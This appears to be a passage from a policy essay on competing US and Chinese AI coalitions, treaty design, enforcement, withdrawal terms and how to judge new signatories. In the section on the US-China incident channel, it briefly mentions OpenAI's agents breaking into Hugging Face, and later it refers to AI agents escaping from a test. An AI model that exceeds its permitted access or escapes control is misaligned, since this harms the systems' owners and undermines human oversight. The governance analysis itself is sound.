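China's group is growing faster, but most of its members probably never had to choose between the two. Iran could hardly have joined an American coalition, and Japan was never likely to join a Chinese organization. The leaked letter also came too late to explain either group's early growth. The countries to watch are those that both sides want and that could plausibly join either, and so far Kazakhstan is the only clear example.

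Ratification has hardly begun. China and Russia have approved WAICO's agreement, but there are no reports of approval by the other 36. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organization does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. That is plausible if members adopt Chinese models and technical standards, whether or not their parliaments ratify the agreement.

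Nine countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States on 15 November: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's summary, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, contains no condition about belonging to other groups.

The San Francisco signatories plan five working groups, on regulation that favors innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The fifth group could take up some safety questions, such as how to prevent the theft of model weights, but its main subject is protecting AI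 from outsiders rather than preventing harm to people.

Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did more than half of Pax Silica's members, so not signing is weak evidence of Kazakhstan's standing with the US government.

### How competition changes the terms

The ten-state example with a trade ban shows what a rival group could do to a safety agreement. A state loses 1.5 on balance by accepting restraint, gains 0.4 from trade with each partner, and wants to join once seven others have joined. The states outside the agreement can trade with one another, so they are already much like a rival group that requires no restraint.

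Now suppose the rival's sponsor also gives each of its members a benefit, such as cheap computing.

| Value of the rival's benefit | Members the safety group needs before others want to join |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 |
| More than 2.1 | Even the tenth state stays out |

The safety group can respond by offering a benefit of the same value, which brings the number back to seven. Members and newcomers gain from this bidding, and the sponsors pay for it.

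The safety group can also demand less. If the rival offers 1 and the safety group halves its demands, so that each member loses 1.25 by restraining itself and gives every state 0.5, the group again needs only seven members. But with all ten states in, each would gain 3.75 from the agreement instead of 7.5. Lower demands are tempting because they need no budget and the lost safety is harder to see than spending.

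The third possibility is that the states split evenly and stay that way. Each state then loses 2 from not trading with the five in the other group, for a total loss of 20 across all ten. A sixth state would lose 1.1 by switching to the safety group, so the trade ban harms every state without adding any members.

An exclusivity rule makes recruitment even harder. Suppose four states enforce the trade ban but let newcomers stay in the rival group and trade with everybody. A newcomer loses 1.5 by restraining itself but gains 1.6 from trade with the four, so it joins, and each later state has the same reason to join. The safety group therefore needs four founders if it allows dual membership, instead of the seven members it needs under an exclusivity rule.

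Goods can leak through states that belong to both agreements. If an outsider could recover just a tenth of its lost trade by buying through such a state, it would no longer benefit from joining. Chips are easy to resell, so the United States has some reason to want exclusive partners when it is trying to keep chips from China. But a safety agreement is meant to get every state to follow its rules, and a state can do that while also belonging to a rival's development fund.

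Neither existing group bans trade with outsiders, so these calculations describe a risk for a future agreement. So far, mostly the second effect has appeared. Two powers are competing for partners, and neither is asking them to accept a safety rule that would require them to give anything up.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

Governments have competed over treaties before. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to outlaw offenses such as hacking and help one another collect electronic evidence. About 80 states have joined, including the United States and Japan. Russia refused to join, objecting mainly to a rule that can let investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government.

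Russia instead pressed for a UN treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the EU opposed the idea but took part in the talks, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote in December 2024. About 70 states, including China, Russia, Britain and many EU members, signed the treaty when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

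More than ten states still joined the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, during the UN talks on a rival treaty. The Council of Europe had long offered training for police and judges in countries that were preparing to join, which gave poorer states a practical reason to do so. Some countries chose both treaties. Brazil, for example, joined the Budapest Convention in 2022 and signed the UN treaty in 2025.

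The two texts also became more alike than their sponsors' quarrel suggested, because the UN negotiators borrowed many definitions of crimes from the Budapest Convention. Human rights groups still criticized the UN version because it lets states request evidence on any serious crime, including acts that some governments criminalize only to silence critics. Opponents who stayed in the negotiations obtained some safeguards, but fewer than they wanted.

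A country can belong to both cybercrime treaties because obeying one rarely means breaking the other. Two AI agreements could coexist in the same way if each required measures such as incident reports or safety tests, but not if one required its members to stop selling chips to members of the other. The cybercrime treaties also did not require any country to give up a strategic technology, so they are a better guide to how smaller countries choose than to how the United States and China would.

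### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two sponsors negotiated with each other while competing for signatories. At their leaders' September summit in Washington, they agreed to the incident channel and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether that definition would have required OpenAI to trigger a warning to China when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

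Before the leaders' next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover model testing and ways to keep human judgment in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of what they settled differ in form and detail.

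| Subject | What is known after Shenzhen | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | People must take part in decisions on major operations | Bessent, in a television interview |
| AI risks in general | The two countries should coordinate more and keep AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account |
| Limits on AI | Some minimal limits would be good | Trump, to NBC |
| Testing of models | No announced result | Nobody |
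| Incident channel | Agreed in September, with no announcement that it is working | Nobody |

Bessent called the military understanding one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide, for example, which operations count as major and whether an officer's two-second approval of a machine's recommendation counts as human involvement.

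The Chinese account supports the general idea but not the details. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump, when asked what the minimal limits were, said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

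The talks have produced one agreed channel and several shared intentions. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A working channel would be the easiest result to check, because officials could announce who answers it, what they must report and how quickly.

### Could a deal between the two bring in the rest?

If the United States and China agreed on a rule and both asked their partners to follow it, a country could not avoid the rule by switching groups. In the ten-state example, a rival group is attractive partly because its members don't have to accept the same restraint. That advantage disappears when both groups ask for the same restraint, and the two sponsors can still compete for partners by offering investment and technology, which doesn't weaken safety.

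Incident warnings would be a good subject for a first deal of this kind. A country outside a warning system doesn't receive the warnings, so it can free ride less than it could under a limit on training. Singapore and the Emirates host large data centers, so they would want to know quickly if AI agents escaped from a test, and they would have information to contribute. Each sponsor could at first pass warnings on to its own partners, and later let them report directly.

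But the American government opposes anything broader. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that the dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Asking 24 partners to adopt a rule agreed with Beijing could look very much like such a drift. Pax Silica also exists partly to help its members compete with China. Bessent himself argued after Shenzhen that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

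China would also have difficulties, because it has told WAICO's members that they may choose their own path and would now be asking them to accept one it had settled with the United States. At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments that joined to gain a voice might refuse even a harmless text if they had no part in writing it. China and the United States could reduce this problem by agreeing only on the rule's purpose and leaving the details to a wider meeting.

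Even a successful deal would leave out most of the world's states, including important ones such as France and Germany, which are in neither WAICO nor the first group of San Francisco signatories. The sponsors would also have to promise not to exempt their own followers. If China let a member host training runs above an agreed limit in return for minerals or a military base, America's partners would ask for the same treatment, and the sponsors would again be competing for countries by offering concessions.

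## Checking whether a new signature changes anything

The number of signatories, which sponsors often use to measure an agreement's progress, can rise without any government or company changing what it does. Even members that keep every promise may have promised only what they were already doing.

Suppose ten states join an AI treaty that requires safety tests before a model's release. Eight of them already required such tests, and a ninth starts to after joining. Among ten states that didn't join, the number requiring tests also rises by one over the same period, from two to three. The treaty may therefore have changed nothing, even though nine of its ten members now comply.

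### Members that would have complied anyway

Political scientists call this problem a selection effect. States that join a treaty differ from those that don't, and those differences can explain why they comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. They argue that this is often because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. Deep treaties need more enforcement, since a state that gives up more has more to gain by cheating.

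Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, found the same pattern in environmental treaties, where compliance is high and often perfect although few have any way to punish violations. In 1985, for example, European governments agreed to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions, a cause of acid rain, to 30% below 1980 levels. They had eight years, but several met the target almost immediately because they were already cleaning up the air in their cities. The United States likewise led the way to a 1972 convention on dumping waste at sea after passing its own law against it.

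A dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard it is to separate selection from a treaty's own influence. Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that those governments were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the conditions that led them to accept the article explained most of the difference. The IMF had long encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting the article.

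Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and restrain them afterward. They compared governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. But such a comparison can only account for recorded differences, which would not include, for example, a finance minister's private determination to open the economy.

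### What treaties achieve on average

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the work and searched 24,096 records to find 224 studies measuring what treaties had achieved. The team combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on other subjects, including the environment, human rights and security, mostly did not.

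Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty designs. Enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. They found signs that successful treaties work more by changing what governments expect of one another than through slow legal processes. If so, a government might change its conduct while negotiating or signing a treaty, well before it takes effect.

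These are averages from a small and uneven sample. There are more than 250,000 treaties, so 224 studies would cover fewer than one in a thousand even if each looked at a different treaty. Selection also affects the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Trade treaties have another advantage because a country harmed by a violation can retaliate with its own tariffs. If a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments lose little and have less reason to act. A country that secretly trained a dangerous AI system would threaten others directly, so they would have a motive to enforce a limit, but they would first have to discover the training.

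### Demanding terms or many members

A treaty that requires more of its members may attract fewer of them. In 1998 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that the order in which states join can ease this problem. If a few committed states write the rules and admit others gradually, the treaty can become more demanding than if all states had negotiated it together, because the least willing states don't shape its initial terms. Michael Gilligan added in 2004 that demanding terms and wide membership conflict mainly when every member has to accept the same rule. If duties can differ, a reluctant state can accept light ones without reducing anyone else's. The ozone treaty, for example, gave developing countries ten more years to comply.

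The governments that wrote the Council of Europe's AI convention chose wide membership. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based partly on interviews with people involved, reports that Germany, France, other EU states and the European Commission cared more about broad participation than about an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious text because the EU's own AI Act would apply to them either way.

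The sharpest disagreement was over private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover them unless a state chose to exempt them. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, would accept binding rules only for governments and companies acting on their behalf. The treaty largely follows the American position, and each state may decide how to deal with other companies. Those companies could see early on that the treaty would require little of them, and their attendance at the meetings fell considerably after a full draft appeared in July 2023.

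On national security, the two sides were reversed. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because countries such as China would then have to accept limits on their security services to join. The EU's member states had insisted on leaving national security out of the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the convention.

### What the convention requires

The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) sets out the result.

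| Subject | What a party must do | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI | Apply the convention's principles, also to companies acting for the government | National security activities and all of national defense |
| Other companies | Address the risks, either by applying the same principles or by "other appropriate measures" | Any particular rule, since the party chooses the measures |
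| Research | Share useful information about risks, where appropriate | Systems not yet available for use, unless testing could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Oversight | Set up an independent body at home and report to the other parties within two years | (nothing) |

A party does not have to apply the convention to its national security activities, though these must still respect international law. The exemptions cover much of what a frontier safety agreement would need to control. A company could train a model far more capable than any now in use without the convention applying, as long as it had not released the model and testing it threatened nobody's rights. A military could do so without meeting either condition.

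The convention had ten signatories on its opening day in September 2024, including the United States, Britain and the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that eleven more had followed, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026. Only the EU ratified the convention in those 21 months.

Each party must declare how it will deal with private companies, but it may wait until it ratifies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, only three of the 21 signatories had made this declaration by late October 2026. Norway and Ukraine made it when they signed, and the EU when it ratified in May 2026. The EU said it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, almost three months before the convention opened for signature.

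The EU, the only party so far, can therefore meet its main duties with a law it already had, as several governments did with the 1985 sulfur targets. The convention might still matter later if a future European Parliament wanted to repeal parts of the AI Act, because opponents could argue that this would break a treaty. But the convention's principles are broad enough that many weaker rules could also comply.

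Negotiators have also gained little so far from limiting the duties on companies to win over the United States, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The convention therefore does not reach the companies that develop most of the leading models, except where European law already applies to them.

### Why so few have ratified

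The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a statement of values, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). A government can claim credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty as soon as it signs, but ratifying may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new laws. Ratifying would also help to start regular meetings of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how each party carries it out. These meetings could not impose penalties, but some governments may not want others to judge their AI policy, especially if competitors face no such review.

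The convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 states, none of which is listed separately as a signatory, so in practice the three would come from the 15 other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last ratification it needs arrives. If that ratification had arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

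The delay also keeps some states from joining. States outside the Council of Europe that did not help write the convention can join only once it is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea were among the countries interested in becoming observers of the committee behind the convention, but they could not yet become parties.

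States have one good reason to ratify early. The parties must agree on rules for their meetings within a year of entry into force, and early members will have the most influence over those rules, which will affect how closely the parties examine one another. Practical help is a weaker reason, because the Council of Europe offers its method for assessing AI's effects on human rights to all states, including those that have not signed.

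Hoxtell expects the convention to enter into force eventually, but even then, reports may not tell outsiders much. Under the Paris climate agreement, for example, governments had to submit new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had done so by September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

### Penalties and detection

Members can punish violations, but a harsher penalty may keep some states from joining, since even an honest state could face a false accusation. In the ten-state example, a member that secretly drops its restraint gains 1.5 on balance. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p* and wrongly punish an honest member with probability *q*. If the penalty is *F*, following the rules is the better choice when

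(*p* − *q*) × *F* > 1.5

In the version with a trade ban on both sides, an eighth state gained 0.5 by joining the first seven. If it means to follow the rules, it joins only when

*q* × *F* < 0.5

| Chance of catching a cheater | Chance of punishing an honest member | Penalty needed to deter cheating | Largest penalty an honest state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.75 | 5 |
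| 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 5 |
| 80% | 5% | 2 | 10 |

When inspectors catch only 30% of cheaters, no penalty works, because one harsh enough to deter cheating also drives honest states away. Catching 50% solves this problem without making membership less attractive. Reducing false accusations helps even more, because it deters cheating and makes joining safer.

Letting inspectors read a company's code makes cheating easier to detect, but the inspectors may also learn the company's secrets. Sponsors would do best to look for checks that catch many cheaters while revealing little, such as counting chips.

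Governments may also fear a penalty because they expect to break the rules. According to Victor, the parties to the ozone treaty settled most of their commitments before agreeing on a procedure for handling violations. By then, the countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only a mild procedure. It handled minor cases, but when Russia openly broke the rules, it took large payments and threats of trade sanctions, both made outside the procedure, to change Russia's behavior.

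Victor concludes that negotiators of a demanding treaty should work out enforcement together with the commitments. The Council of Europe convention postpones much of the work on enforcement, since it leaves the format of reports to a later meeting. The delay matters little while the duties are light, but an agreement to limit frontier training would need inspections and penalties from the first day, even if this meant starting with fewer members.

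### The right to leave

Joining an agreement is less risky if a state can leave at short notice. Suppose a state gains 1 unit of benefit from membership, but there is a 10% chance that an outsider catches up, after which the state loses 1 unit for every further month of restraint. With four months' notice, its expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units, so it joins. With twelve months' notice, its expected loss is 1.2 units, so it stays out. But a short notice period also gives the state less warning if another member leaves.

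| Agreement | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 3 months | No reason required |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events must threaten the state's supreme interests |
| Proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 12 months | The leaver helps neutralize its large chip clusters and similar assets |
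| Paris climate agreement | 1 year | Not in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | One state's notice ended the treaty for all |

(*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives six months for the nuclear treaty, but the treaty's Article X requires three.)

The proposal for a four-month notice period for withdrawal assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, while some less capable states remain outside. It bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when it saw an outsider start building one could be free of the limit by the time the data center was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, the proposal would leave out the right to withdraw.

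The proposal would also have the whole agreement expire after five years unless the parties act. During those five years, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the computing limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

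MIRI's team suggests ending its agreement when three conditions are met, instead of on a fixed date: broad agreement that methods for keeping superintelligence safe are effective, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, internationally monitored development project. A government can't tell when or whether these conditions will be met, so it may hesitate to join. A fixed date is easier to accept, but under a five-year limit, companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race as soon as it expired.

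The two plans also protect different states. A four-month exit mainly protects a member that fears a state outside the agreement. Under MIRI's plan, a departing state must give a year of notice and loses its chips. This protects the members that stay, because a state could not build up its computing capacity inside the agreement and then leave with it.

North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was out, claiming that it needed to wait only one more day. Many other parties still do not accept that it left lawfully. It had kept its reactor and a store of used fuel. It extracted plutonium for weapons from that fuel and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

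Under terms like MIRI's, North Korea would have had to give up the reactor and the fuel before leaving the treaty. But North Korea shortened its three-month notice period to a day and could have ignored this duty too, so the terms would have worked only if other states had been ready to enforce them. North Korea's neighbors knew that it had expelled inspectors in late December 2002 and restarted its reactor early in 2003, but they did not agree on a response strong enough to stop it.

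Even if a treaty gives its members no right to leave, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw, in narrow cases, if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members might qualify. Naming this risk in the treaty would make the argument harder to use, because the parties would have foreseen it.

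### Four questions about a new signatory

Outsiders can judge a new signature by asking four things:

1. Does the signatory control something that matters, such as a frontier developer, a large stock of chips or a step in making them?
2. Has its law or conduct changed since it signed, by more than that of similar states or companies that did not sign?
3. Can outsiders verify the change?
4. Has its signature made another one more likely?

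Albania, the latest state to sign the Council of Europe convention, does poorly on these checks so far. It has no frontier developer and makes no advanced chips. It has not declared how it will deal with private companies, and its signature alone changed no law, so there is nothing yet to verify. If Albania passes an AI law, the convention may not be the reason, because the country is negotiating to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act as a member anyway.

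No other state had signed by late October, four months after Albania did. But Albania could still help bring in others. It belongs to the Council of Europe, so its ratification would count toward the three from member states that the convention needs to take effect. A ratification by the United States would not count toward those three, even though the United States has far more control over AI development.

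Meta's signature on the White House Accord is a useful corporate case because its first deadlines are close. Meta trains large models and owns some of the world's largest data centers, so it clearly controls something that matters. Its draft seems to have helped bring in the other five signatories, though apparently nobody has joined since.

It will be easier to judge in early 2027 whether the Accord has changed Meta's conduct. Anyone can check whether Meta names an outside auditor by the 31 December deadline, but outsiders will learn the auditor's findings only if somebody publishes them. Meta also wrote the promises itself, so it may have chosen ones it was going to keep anyway. If Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, hire similar auditors in the same months, the Accord probably had little effect on what Meta did.
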